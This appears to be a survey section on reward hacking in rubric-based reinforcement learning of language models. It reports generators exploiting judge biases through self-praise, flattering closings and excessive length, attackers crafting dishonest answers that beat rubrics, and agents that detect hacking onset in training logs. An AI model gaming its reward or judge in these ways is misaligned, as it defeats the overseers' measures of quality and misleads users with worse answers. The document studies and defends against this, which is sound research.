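The model trained on the weighted sum answered a prompt that said only "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter but barely improved their appropriateness. A strong drift penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, but only by preventing most of the learning.

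Grouping helps because meeting a criterion adds nothing to the score unless the rest of its group is also met. If a group has three criteria and the generator meets each of the other two half the time, independently, meeting the third adds a quarter of the group's weight on average. The generator therefore gains little from an isolated fact compared with completing a nearly finished group. However, the judge must enforce several conditions at once, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that the most common kind of false credit occurs in this task.

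Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the weighted sum was clearly part of the problem. But adding one criterion about staying on point recovered nearly as much, which also supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, although the new criterion covers almost the same thing as the physicians' test. Combining the new criterion with one overall score gave the highest appropriateness, 44.1, which was still 10 points below the untrained model.

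The effect also depends on the type of task. On a similar measure, training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

### Deciding when to stop

A developer who can't prevent over-optimisation can at least stop training before over-optimisation does much harm. The training judge's score doesn't help decide when to stop because it keeps rising, and frequent checks by a panel of three frontier models are expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal called the self-internalisation gap, which needs no outside judge.

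They put the rubric in the generator's prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable the same generator finds each answer with the rubric in its prompt and without it. The gap is

$$\Delta=\ell_{\text{without rubric}}-\ell_{\text{with rubric}}$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If the averages are −1.2 and −0.9, the gap is −0.3. This means that removing the rubric makes each token about 26% less probable on average. A gap close to zero means that the generator has learned to write without the rubric much as it would with it.

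In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judges, the gap came closest to zero partway through training, then levelled off or widened again. It was always closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. The gap works as a signal because the answers written with the rubric remain good throughout training. In medicine, even the untrained generator scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the rubric, about twice the best score it reached through training without the rubric.

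The practical benefit was small in these experiments. In medical runs with generators of three sizes, stopping at the gap's best point would have lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for following the training judge.

A more serious limit is that the gap measures progress in following the rubric, so it cannot show that the rubric is incomplete. Under the strong judge, the gap kept improving until training ended and gave no reason to stop, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

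### Rubric dropout

Another approach is to make the reward harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly removes some of the criteria at each training step and calculates the reward from the rest, keeping at least three. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, since GRPO would otherwise compare scores based on different criteria. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

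The idea is that a shortcut such as opening every answer with a tidy summary should no longer pay off every time. On average, dropout leaves each answer's advantage unchanged apart from a scale factor that GRPO removes. It does add noise, however, and the noise is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. For a dropout rate $f$, the variance it adds before GRPO's scaling is

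$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $\delta_k$ is the answer's result on criterion $k$ minus the group's average. Suppose one answer leads its group by a full point on a single criterion of weight 4, and another leads by a full point on four criteria of weight 1. Their average advantages are equal, but at a 50% dropout rate the variances are 4 and 1. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition rather than a proven mechanism. It fits the earlier finding that a model ignored a trigger that fooled its checker only half the time.

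They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as a reference judge. The medical test was HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations, and the science test was ResearchQA, a set of research questions. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600. False credits are criteria that the training judge accepted and the reference judge rejected.

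| | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, best reference score | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Medicine, late reference score | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, late false credits | 40.4% | 38.9% | 37.2% |
| Science, best reference score | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Science, late reference score | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, late false credits | 37.3% | 29.8% | 29.5% |

Dropout slows the decline but does not stop it. In science, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak when no dropout was used and 16.4 points with the higher dropout rate. In medicine, the peaks hardly differ, so a developer who knew when to stop would gain little from dropout.

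The medical gains could also be chance. The researchers trained nearly every configuration only once, but they ran 50% dropout twice on the 4-billion-parameter medical model. Late in training, the two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1, against 23.2 without dropout. The 3.1-point difference between these identical set-ups is larger than the 2-point gain in the table. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing. In medicine, the researchers tried dropout rates from 20% to 60%, and only 60% did worse than no dropout, probably because too little of the rubric was left.

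Many rubrics repeat the same requirement in several criteria, which weakens the method. If three criteria share a requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group as a unit, which improved the late reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

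Dropout cannot supply a criterion that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty criteria before training, and developers could use both methods.

### Can language models check language models?

All these studies use other language models to measure one language model's failures. These reference judges will miss some of the false credits if they share the training judge's mistakes, and if they are too strict, they will label credits as false that a human expert would have allowed.

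Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. They used macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally and has a maximum of 100. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, which supports treating it as the weaker judge.

GPT-OSS-120B, however, scored 80.2 and 80.1, so it agreed with the experts as well as the panel did. When the panel rejected a criterion that GPT-OSS-120B had credited, there was no strong reason to assume the panel was right. The exploitation rates of 15–28% under the strong judge may therefore include many panel errors. The rising rates under the weak judge are harder to attribute to such errors, but the experts had graded answers from older GPT-4 models rather than from models trained to score well with a judge.

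Requiring all three panel judges to agree helps less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another or best explains a situation. The number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth is

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. On the main dataset, this was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. Three judges with the same correlation would be worth about 1.7. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never have been wrong together. The correlation may be different for medical rubrics, but in Mahmoud and colleagues' data too, the panel's unanimous verdicts matched the experts no better than its individual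 members did.

Judges also share errors when they grade with rubrics. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judges with human labels on seven benchmarks, including HealthBench. One of the judges, Jev, outputs only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, three language-model judges made the same error in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated Jev's errors.

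Yang and colleagues respond that a judge with a constant bias cannot make one curve fall while another rises. That is right, but a bias need not be constant. A judge biased against long answers will give a generator lower scores as its answers get longer. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by planting known biases in the training judge. Having experts read the trained models' answers would be more direct, but none of the three training studies from 2026 did this.

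Reference judges can also disagree sharply with each other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two judges compare answers from its untrained and trained models without a rubric. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model, in 65.7% and 93.6% of the pairs they decided. In science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90.3% of the pairs it decided, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in only 1.2%. The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused, and only DeepSeek-V4-Pro considered the extra material worth the length. Someone would have to decide how much detail readers want before a more accurate judge could settle this disagreement.

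## Judges with planted biases: which flaws a model finds, and when

Disagreements between reference judges are hard to settle because nobody can observe the true quality of an answer. In ordinary training, researchers also can't easily tell when the generator began exploiting a judge's biases, or which ones it is exploiting, since several usually act at once. Wang and colleagues describe a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. They get around these problems by planting a bias of their own in the judge, using a test environment called CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL).

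### A clean judge and a bonus

CHERRL uses two judges. One scores each answer against a rubric in the usual way, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other only checks whether the answer has a chosen feature. The training reward is

$$r = c + \alpha\, b$$

where $c$ is the first judge's "clean" score, $b$ is 1 if the second judge detects the feature and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus. In the main experiments $\alpha$ is 0.5, which is a lot. An answer with a clean score of 0.6 and a line of self-praise gets 1.1, so it beats a perfect answer without one.

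The researchers planted four biases:

- Lexical: particular words, such as "empower" in one run and closings with "feel free" in another.
- Format: a rigid structure in three parts.
- Tone: blessing phrases and similar warm closings.
- Self-praise: a remark that the answer is good or meets the user's needs.

They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a dataset of instruction-following tasks. There were eight runs, each with one bias. Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B.

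A "clean" score excludes the bonus but can still be biased, because the first judge is an ordinary language model with biases of its own. Two of the researchers scored answers from 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps, and the clean scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.095. That is fairly close, but it doesn't show whether the judge's errors lean in a consistent direction, which a generator could exploit. Still, the researchers know exactly how much of each reward comes from the bonus, whereas auditors looking for unknown biases have to infer the reward from odd behaviour.

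### Dating the onset

Wang and colleagues track two quantities to determine when hacking starts. The first is the reward gap, the average difference between the training reward and the clean score. Each bonus is worth 0.5, so a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of answers received it. The second is the share of high-scoring answers (those with a training reward of at least 0.99) that contain the shortcut. A simple pattern matcher, separate from the second judge, checks whether an answer contains the shortcut.

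Onset is the first step at which both the gap and the prevalence, averaged over five steps, reach their thresholds. The researchers tried 12 pairs of thresholds, ranging from 0.08 to 0.12 for the gap and from 15% to 30% for prevalence. They took the most common result as the onset and reported the full range.

The prevalence condition is weaker than it sounds. An answer with the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to count as high-scoring, while an answer without it needs 0.99, so the shortcut will be overrepresented among high-scoring answers. Neither condition requires the clean score to stop rising, although Wang and colleagues include that in their definition of reward hacking. The onset is therefore best understood as the point where the generator begins to use the shortcut regularly, and the answers may not get worse until later.

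### Six runs out of eight

The table gives the onset for each run and the trained model's score on a benchmark from the same domain. The untrained model scored 31.7 on the instruction-following benchmark and 42.8 on HealthBench. Training on the clean score alone raised these to 33.3 and 47.4.

| Dataset | Planted bias | Onset, in training steps (range) | Score in the same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
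| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 (115–161) | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | No hacking | – |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 (91–95) | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Format | No hacking | – |

All six models that hacked did worse in their own domain than the models trained on the clean score, but by widely varying amounts. On HealthBench, the models that learned to add friendly closings still scored slightly higher than the untrained model, while the one that learned to praise itself scored 6.7 points lower.

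General benchmarks would have been a poor way to detect the hacking. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising VerInstruct model scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model and 8.5 after clean training. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge favors some of the same patterns. This is plausible because the deceptive generators in the Meta and Yale experiment also did well on Arena-Hard, though differences of two points may also be noise. Scores on a writing benchmark fell from 4.5 to between 3.3 and 4.0 in the hacked models, but clean training also lowered them, to 4.4 and 4.1.

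Wang and colleagues attribute the two runs without hacking to the rarity of the rewarded features. Blessing phrases are rare in answers to VerInstruct's tasks, and rigid formats are rare in medical answers. This makes sense under GRPO, because a bonus has no effect unless at least one answer in a group earns it. A feature that appears in 1% of answers turns up in about 8% of groups of eight, while one that appears in 10% turns up in 57%. The researchers expect longer training would eventually have led to hacking in these runs too, but didn't test this.

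### Features that accompany good answers

For the six other runs, Wang and colleagues propose that a generator finds a bias sooner if the rewarded feature already tends to accompany good answers. They measure this with an odds ratio, using answers from the first 60 steps and counting an answer as good if its clean score is above 0.5:

$$\text{odds ratio}=\frac{\text{odds of the feature among good answers}}{\text{odds of the feature among other answers}}$$

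Suppose 20 of 100 good answers and 32 of 100 other answers contain self-praise. The odds of self-praise are 20 to 80, or 0.25, in the good answers and 32 to 68, or 0.47, in the others. The odds ratio is 0.25/0.47, or 0.53, so self-praise is less common in good answers. A ratio of 1 would mean no association.

The self-praise bias had the two latest onsets, with ratios of 0.53 on VerInstruct and 0.57 on HealthBench. The format bias came next, with a ratio of 0.86. The lexical and tone biases had ratios between 0.91 and 1.09, and the generator was exploiting all of them by step 116.

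The proposed mechanism is that training makes good answers more common as the generator learns the task, so any feature that accompanies them becomes more common too. A feature of poor answers would spread only if the bonus for it outweighed the training pressure against it.

Six runs are weak evidence for this. If the ratios and onsets were unrelated, a ranking at least this close to the predicted one would occur about 3% of the time. That figure assumes the six cases are independent, but two are self-praise and two others, the lexical and tone biases on HealthBench, both reward friendly closings. A fair summary is that models took a long time to find self-praise and found most of the other biases sooner.

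Wang and colleagues also varied the bonus size for two of the biases, and their figures contradict their conclusion that the relationship held each time.

| Bonus | Planted bias | Odds ratio, first 30 steps | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Format (VerInstruct) | 0.93 | 0.88 | 316 |
| 0.3 | Lexical (HealthBench) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 133 |
| 0.5 | Format (VerInstruct) | 1.01 | 0.86 | 301 |
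| 0.5 | Lexical (HealthBench) | 0.78 | 0.91 | 91 |
| 1.0 | Format (VerInstruct) | 1.07 | 0.95 | 262 |
| 1.0 | Lexical (HealthBench) | 0.81 | 0.87 | 70 |

In this pair, a higher odds ratio did not mean an earlier onset. The format bias had the higher ratio at every bonus size over the first 30 steps, and at two of the three over the first 60, yet the generator always took far longer to exploit it than the other bias. The odds ratio may still matter, but something else clearly matters more here. Frequency is an obvious candidate, because an odds ratio does not measure how often a feature appears.

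### How fast a shortcut spreads

Once hacking had begun, use of the shortcut grew by at least 40% within 100 steps in every run except the one with the format bias. Wang and colleagues suggest the format was harder for a small model to produce. When they asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature 300 times, it produced the format in 66% of attempts, compared with 95% for self-praise, 98.7% for tone and 100% for the lexical feature.

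Changing the bonus gives this idea some support. With the standard bonus, the lexical shortcut on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% of the measured answers in 18 steps. The format took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, and it took almost exactly as long when the bonus was 0.3 or 1.0. If a bonus more than three times as large doesn't speed up learning, a weak incentive is probably not what was holding it back. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation also mutes changes in the size of a bonus.)

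But a model that can produce a format two times out of three when asked should be able to use it in more than 30% of its answers. Alternatively, the format may have interfered with the task. VerInstruct's prompts include constraints, and a fixed three-part structure may break some of them and lower the clean score. Only one bias was found slowly, so any difference between the format and the other features fits the data equally well. A better test would be to train a larger model that produces the format easily, or to teach the format to Qwen3-4B first.

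### Would the same run give the same onset?

Wang and colleagues compare biases using one run per setting, so the value of the comparison depends on how much the onset varies by chance. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides the best evidence on this, from 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems with known grading loopholes. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers exploit a loophole.

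They ran each of eight training set-ups ten times with different random seeds, then repeatedly split the ten runs in half and used one half's median onset to predict the other's. The average error was 23.5%, and single runs would vary more than medians of five. If CHERRL's onsets vary similarly, the order of those at steps 68, 91 and 116 means very little. The gap between those three and the two self-praise runs, at steps 460 and 478, is too big to dismiss as this kind of variation.

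Deng and colleagues also found that a model that hacked more often before training could take longer to reach the onset than one that hacked less. With the same starting model, the onset changed with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem. More answers per problem could bring it forward, as one would expect if the generator first has to find the loophole by chance. Starting with the easy problems also tended to make it earlier. They suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few correct answers compete with the hacks.

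Their simulator, SimHack, uses these patterns to predict the onset before a run starts. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. It draws a batch of simulated answers, raises or lowers the probabilities according to which answers earned high rewards, and repeats. It estimates from earlier runs how much a hack on one problem encourages hacks on others. After fitting it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the researchers predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of 11.3%, about half the error of an estimate from five real runs of the larger model.

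The researchers used SimHack to choose four new orderings of the same problems. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these than with four ordinary orderings, and the share of correct, honest solutions before it began was slightly higher. Changing the training set-up may therefore help when nobody can fix the evaluator. However, SimHack needs example runs from the same environment and a way to recognise the hack, so it can't predict hacking through a loophole that nobody has seen.

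### From planted flaws to natural ones

A judge's natural biases are usually less regular than a fixed bonus of 0.5. They may be small, apply only sometimes, or depend on the subject. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) predicts, before training, which of a real judge's own flaws a generator will exploit first. It finds that exposure, which takes into account how often the generator already produces answers that trigger a flaw, predicts this better than the judge's accuracy or false-acceptance rate. The researchers tested their predictions on judges left out of the original analysis and on runs that began only after the predictions were recorded, which is a much stronger design than explaining six onsets afterwards.

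This is compatible with Deng and colleagues' finding that the initial hacking rate doesn't determine when hacking sets in. Exposure helps to rank several flaws that the same generator could exploit in the same training run. It needn't predict the step at which one particular flaw takes over, especially when the model or the training set-up changes. A developer could therefore sample answers from the untrained generator, see which of the judge's known flaws they already trigger, and fix those first.

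CHERRL also plants only undeserved rewards, whereas real judges reject good answers too. Egashira and colleagues found that consistent false rejections in arithmetic did about as much harm as random noise. But *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that these are the errors that generalise from a language-model judge to the model it trains. Where judges share a doubt about some kind of answer, the trained model learns to refuse, and using a jury of judges doesn't remove the problem. Researchers could study this in CHERRL by subtracting the bonus instead of adding it.

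### Looking for the onset in training logs

Developers don't have a clean score to compare with the training reward. Wang and colleagues therefore built a language-model agent, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), that works from an ordinary training log. The log contains the step number, prompt, answer, training reward and rubric, but not the clean score or the bonus. The agent can read samples, run statistical checks, write Python code and keep notes on its hypotheses.

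In successful cases, the agent compared early and late answers, picked out a suspicious pattern and measured how common it was at widely spaced steps. It then examined the steps where the pattern was spreading. The table compares the agent with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and with a simple monitor that reads three examples, including the model's reasoning, at each of 16 fixed steps. Errors are averages over the runs in which the detector raised an alarm.

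| Detector | Error from the onset, in steps | Distance outside the onset range, in steps | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 20 | 2 | 0 of 6 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 28 | 3 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 33 | 13 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 45 | 14 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 46 | 37 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku | 70 | 55 | 0 of 6 |
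| Fixed monitor | 72 | 57 | 3 of 6 |
| Fixed monitor that also sees the reward | 100 | 85 | 3 of 6 |

An error of about 20 steps is small enough for choosing an earlier checkpoint to return to. Most of RHDA's error with Qwen3.5-plus came from the format run, where its estimate was 82 steps late but still within the wide onset range. The comparison with Claude Code running the same Qwen model suggests that the specialised tools and procedure helped, though six runs are too few to establish by how much.

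Wang and colleagues tested the detectors only on the six runs that hacked, so their results don't measure false alarms. A detector that raised an alarm on every log would also have caught all six. An easy first check would have been to test the agent on the four other runs they already had, two in which the planted bias never took hold and two trained on the clean score alone. The false-alarm rate matters a great deal to developers, because most logs will show some change in style and stopping a healthy run is expensive.

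The agent was also better at detecting when the hacking began than at identifying the bias behind it. With Qwen3.5-397B, it dated the start of self-praise on HealthBench to step 459, one step early, but described the problem as a formatting template. It labelled the friendly closings as self-praise in one run and as excessive length in another. A developer who trusted those labels might correct the wrong bias after rolling back to the appropriate checkpoint.

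Finally, the agent read complete logs after training had ended, with no limit on tool calls. When it was allowed only a few calls, it often placed the onset near the end of the run, when the shortcut was already widespread. Another model, Qwen3-235B, made the same error on the VerInstruct lexical run. It recognised the hacking but mostly compared the first step with the last, and it reported an onset at step 631, more than 500 steps late.

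## Rubrics written by language models: testing criteria with an adversary before training

Developers can look for faulty criteria before training starts by trying to write bad answers that satisfy the rubric. A language model can do this thousands of times.

Testing criteria with an adversary matters more now that language models write most training rubrics. Clinicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, but few developers can pay experts to write them for every prompt in a training set. A language model can turn a question into a list of criteria in seconds.

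A rubric written by a language model can look thorough and still reward a bad answer, because the model writes it without seeing how a generator will try to satisfy it. In an example from *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Other rubrics include the right criterion, but the wording is so loose that a wrong answer passes. A model writing a rubric from memory may also not know what a good report should contain, as *DR Tulu* (2025) points out in its work on training models to write research reports.

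### Questions the evidence cannot answer

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests rubric writers on 169 tasks that have no supportable answer. Each task has a question that presses for a confident conclusion and a small packet of documents, which is the only evidence allowed. An honest answer has to explain why no such conclusion is justified, for example because the packet contains too little evidence, credible sources in it contradict each other, or the question rests on a false premise.

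Every task also has a certificate, which lists what an honest answer must acknowledge and which claims it may and may not make. The test has four stages:

1. A language model reads the question and documents and writes a rubric that scores answers from 0 to 100. Its prompt gives no hint that the question is unanswerable.
2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible, honest or not.
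3. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, uses the rubric to score this answer and an honest one prepared in advance, without knowing which is which.
4. A checker, again Opus 5, decides whether the attacker's answer violates the certificate.

If $J$ is the judge's score, $a^*$ the attacker's answer and $a_0$ the honest one, the rubric counts as exploited when

$$J(a^*) \ge J(a_0) \quad\text{and}\quad a^* \text{ violates the certificate}$$

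A harsh rubric that gives the honest answer 40 and a dishonest one 30 therefore passes, while a tie counts against the rubric.

One task uses extracts from a 2022 review of ivermectin as a COVID-19 drug. The extracts report no trials on preventing infection and very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. The answer must still give a single probability that ivermectin prevents these outcomes, to one decimal place and without hedging. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric with seven criteria, which gave 15 points for a percentage in the right format, 15 for avoiding any expression of uncertainty, and 20 for putting the probability at 0.0%, on the grounds that no trial existed.

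The attacker answered 0.0% and scored 100. The honest answer, which explained that the documents gave no basis for a probability, scored 36. A lack of trials leaves the probability unknown, but under the rubric it counted as proof that the drug never works. The criteria look good because they are specific, easy to check and tied to the documents, but even a judge that applied them perfectly would have scored the wrong answer higher.

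### How often the attacks succeeded

Eleven models wrote rubrics for the same 150 tasks. Attacks succeeded on 8% of the rubrics by Opus 5, 10–11% for three versions of GPT-5.6, 13–18% for six other models and 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. The small gaps between neighbouring models could be due to chance. The kind of task mattered more than which model wrote the rubric. Attacks on rubrics by three older Claude models succeeded for 52–60% of the tasks with too little evidence, 16–24% of those with conflicting sources and none of those with a false premise.

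Of the 2,100 attacks with complete records, 522 violated the certificate, and all but eight of those 522 scored at least as high as the honest answer. Since the rubrics seldom kept a dishonest answer from scoring well once the attacker had written one, the better rubrics probably worked by making an honest answer the easiest way to score well.

Qin and colleagues also report results on 45 harder tasks, chosen because attacks had already succeeded on them against at least two of three reference writers. The attack success rate on these tasks ranged from 36% for Opus 5 to 98% for Haiku 4.5. When the researchers turned each certificate into a rubric, no attack succeeded. This suggests that good rubrics are possible for these tasks, but the setup partly guaranteed the result because the same certificate supplied both the rubric and the final check.

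Qin and colleagues also tried a crude rubric, identical for every task, that asked for a decisive, well-cited answer and penalised hedging. Attacks on it succeeded 64% of the time, less often than attacks on the rubrics written by seven of the eleven models. They suggest that specific criteria can guide the attacker, since a criterion such as "state the threshold" identifies exactly which unsupported claim to make. But Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 models also wrote task-specific rubrics, and attacks on those succeeded less often than attacks on the crude one, so specificity alone can't be the problem.

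Chance also affects whether the attacker can beat a rubric. Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, and on 27 tasks the attacker beat some of the six but not others. A developer who generates one rubric per prompt and never tests it is relying on luck to get one that an attacker can't beat.

Better instructions helped somewhat. The researchers told three models to write rubrics that rewarded faithful use of the evidence and penalised overclaiming. The success rate on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only Sonnet 5's drop is larger than chance would easily explain, and even that is doubtful after allowing for three comparisons.

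### Who decides that an answer is dishonest

All these rates depend on the checker. To measure how much, Qin and colleagues changed only the checker and kept fixed Opus 5's rubrics for the 45 hard tasks, GPT-5.5's attacks on those rubrics, and the judge's scores.

| Checker | Exploited rubrics | Prepared honest answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 of 45 (33.3%) | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 34 of 45 (75.6%) | 3 |
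| Gemini-3.8-flash | 30 of 45 (66.7%) | 0 |

The three checkers agreed on the 15 attacks that Opus 5 flagged, but at least one of the other two flagged each of 21 more. GPT-5.6-sol may have flagged some of these for being incomplete rather than dishonest, since it also rejected two of the supposedly honest answers for leaving out points that the certificate required. It rejected a third for crediting a figure to the wrong organisation. No human has reviewed the disputed answers. One of the researchers had earlier agreed with Opus on 38 of 40 verdicts, but on different answers.

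The 8–26% figures come from Opus 5, the most lenient checker here, so they may be too low, and the ranking of the models might change under another checker. Adding checkers wouldn't fully solve this, because they would all read the same certificates and repeat any mistakes in them.

### Rubrics that reward refusal

A rubric that gave full marks to every refusal would get a perfect score on the impossible tasks, but a generator trained on it would learn to refuse questions it could answer. To catch such rubrics, Qin and colleagues added 48 answerable controls, 36 of which resemble the impossible tasks. For instance, such a control may ask for "all" the members of a set that the documents list in full.

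Each control comes with a correct answer, a polished refusal and a confident wrong answer. Three Claude models wrote rubrics for the controls, and the correct answer came first in all 144 cases. That rules out blatant bias towards refusal but little else, since the crude rubric never preferred a refusal or a wrong answer either. The refusals were also easy to beat because nobody had tailored them to the rubric. When the researchers asked the attacker to tailor them, it declined and gave the correct answer in 11 of 36 cases, and its other 25 attempts failed.

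The researchers did not run the controls on the rubrics written with the extra instruction about evidence, so some of the improvement with those rubrics could have come from rewarding caution too much.

Certificates can also be biased toward one answer. An early certificate for a question about whether vitamin D reduces mortality accepted a flat "no" as honest. The evidence was insufficient to support either answer, so the researchers rewrote the certificate to reject an unsupported "no" as well as an unsupported "yes".

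### Choosing among ordinary answers

An attacker that reads the rubric and is told to ignore honesty is a severe test. Qin and colleagues also ran a test closer to normal use on 18 of the hard tasks. Claude Sonnet wrote five answers to each question without seeing the rubric, and the judge used a rubric written by Opus to pick the best one.

For five tasks, none of the five answers was honest, so no rubric could have selected an honest one. For each of the other 13, the rubric selected an honest answer. Overall, 27.8% of the selected answers violated the certificate, compared with 44.4% for a random choice. A rubric that an attacker can beat may therefore still be useful for choosing among a few ordinary answers.

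Training falls between these two tests, because the generator usually can't see the rubric but keeps shifting towards whatever scores well. Qin and colleagues did not train a generator, so their results don't show how many of these faults a generator would find during training.

### Attacking and repairing a rubric

*Rubric Armor* uses attacks to improve a rubric. In each round, an attacker tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task badly, and describes the defect. The attack succeeds if a judge gives the answer full marks under the rubric and a second judge, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms that the defect is real and serious. A repair model then makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the defect. The system keeps the change only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer confirms that the change preserves the other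 valid criteria. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three in a row produce no accepted change.

Yang and colleagues measured how often the rubrics scored the better of two answers higher, on nine sets of answer pairs. Rubrics that Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote directly from the question averaged 70.11%, compared with 73.97% for the best competing method and 77.09% for RubricArmor. The rubrics grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on one benchmark, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

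Working from an actual bad answer was important. Accuracy was 71.69% when the attacker only described possible faults in the rubric, and 72.80% when it wrote answers that met the criteria but had no deliberate defect. A model asked to criticise its own rubric may "repair" a fault that isn't there and end up penalising good answers.

Accuracy on fixed pairs is a poor guide to training results, as earlier sections showed, but Yang and colleagues also trained three generators, using GRPO on 2,000 real user queries with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The table gives results on HealthBench-Hard and on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general requests that corrects for answer length. GPT-4.1 was the judge for both.

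| Test and generator | Before training | Directly written rubrics | Best competing method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 24.3 |
| AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9 | 30.2 | 32.4 | 33.6 |
| AlpacaEval, Qwen3-4B | 40.0 | 41.7 | 42.2 | 42.4 |
| HealthBench-Hard, Qwen2.5-3B | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.6 | 27.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9 | 29.6 | 30.8 | 32.2 |
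| HealthBench-Hard, Qwen3-4B | 35.3 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 37.9 |

The gains carried over to training. The method consistently beat directly written rubrics, but its lead over the best competing method was sometimes tiny. The HealthBench-Hard results are more persuasive than the others because physicians wrote those criteria and the training never used them, but the medical experiments described earlier showed that HealthBench scores can rise while answers become less appropriate. Yang and colleagues call their results "indirect evidence" of less reward hacking. Direct evidence would require comparing the training reward with a reference judge's scores throughout a run.

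### Rubrics as measuring instruments

Some rubrics, such as a company's general rules for how its assistant should behave, apply to every prompt, so a flaw in one affects the whole training run. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a project at Amazon, treats such a policy rubric as a measuring instrument and tests it together with the judge that uses it. It examines whether the criteria are well formed, whether different judges give similar scores, whether the scores match human preferences, and how easily an attacker can fool the judge.

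In the last test, an attacker writes 500 answers per criterion, trying to score well while defeating the criterion's purpose. The fool rate is the share of these answers that score at least 7 out of 10 and that a separate verifier labels as exploits without seeing the score.

Roy and colleagues tested six sources of rubrics, and none was best on every measure. The source with the lowest fool rate, 29.7%, also had the lowest agreement between judges, and its criteria applied to only 3% of prompts in one dataset. PReMISE's own rubrics, which it derives from human comparisons, started with a fool rate of 46.4%. Roy and colleagues attribute this to the rubrics' specificity, much as Qin and colleagues do. If a criterion requires claims to be based on evidence, the attacker can add text that looks like citations.

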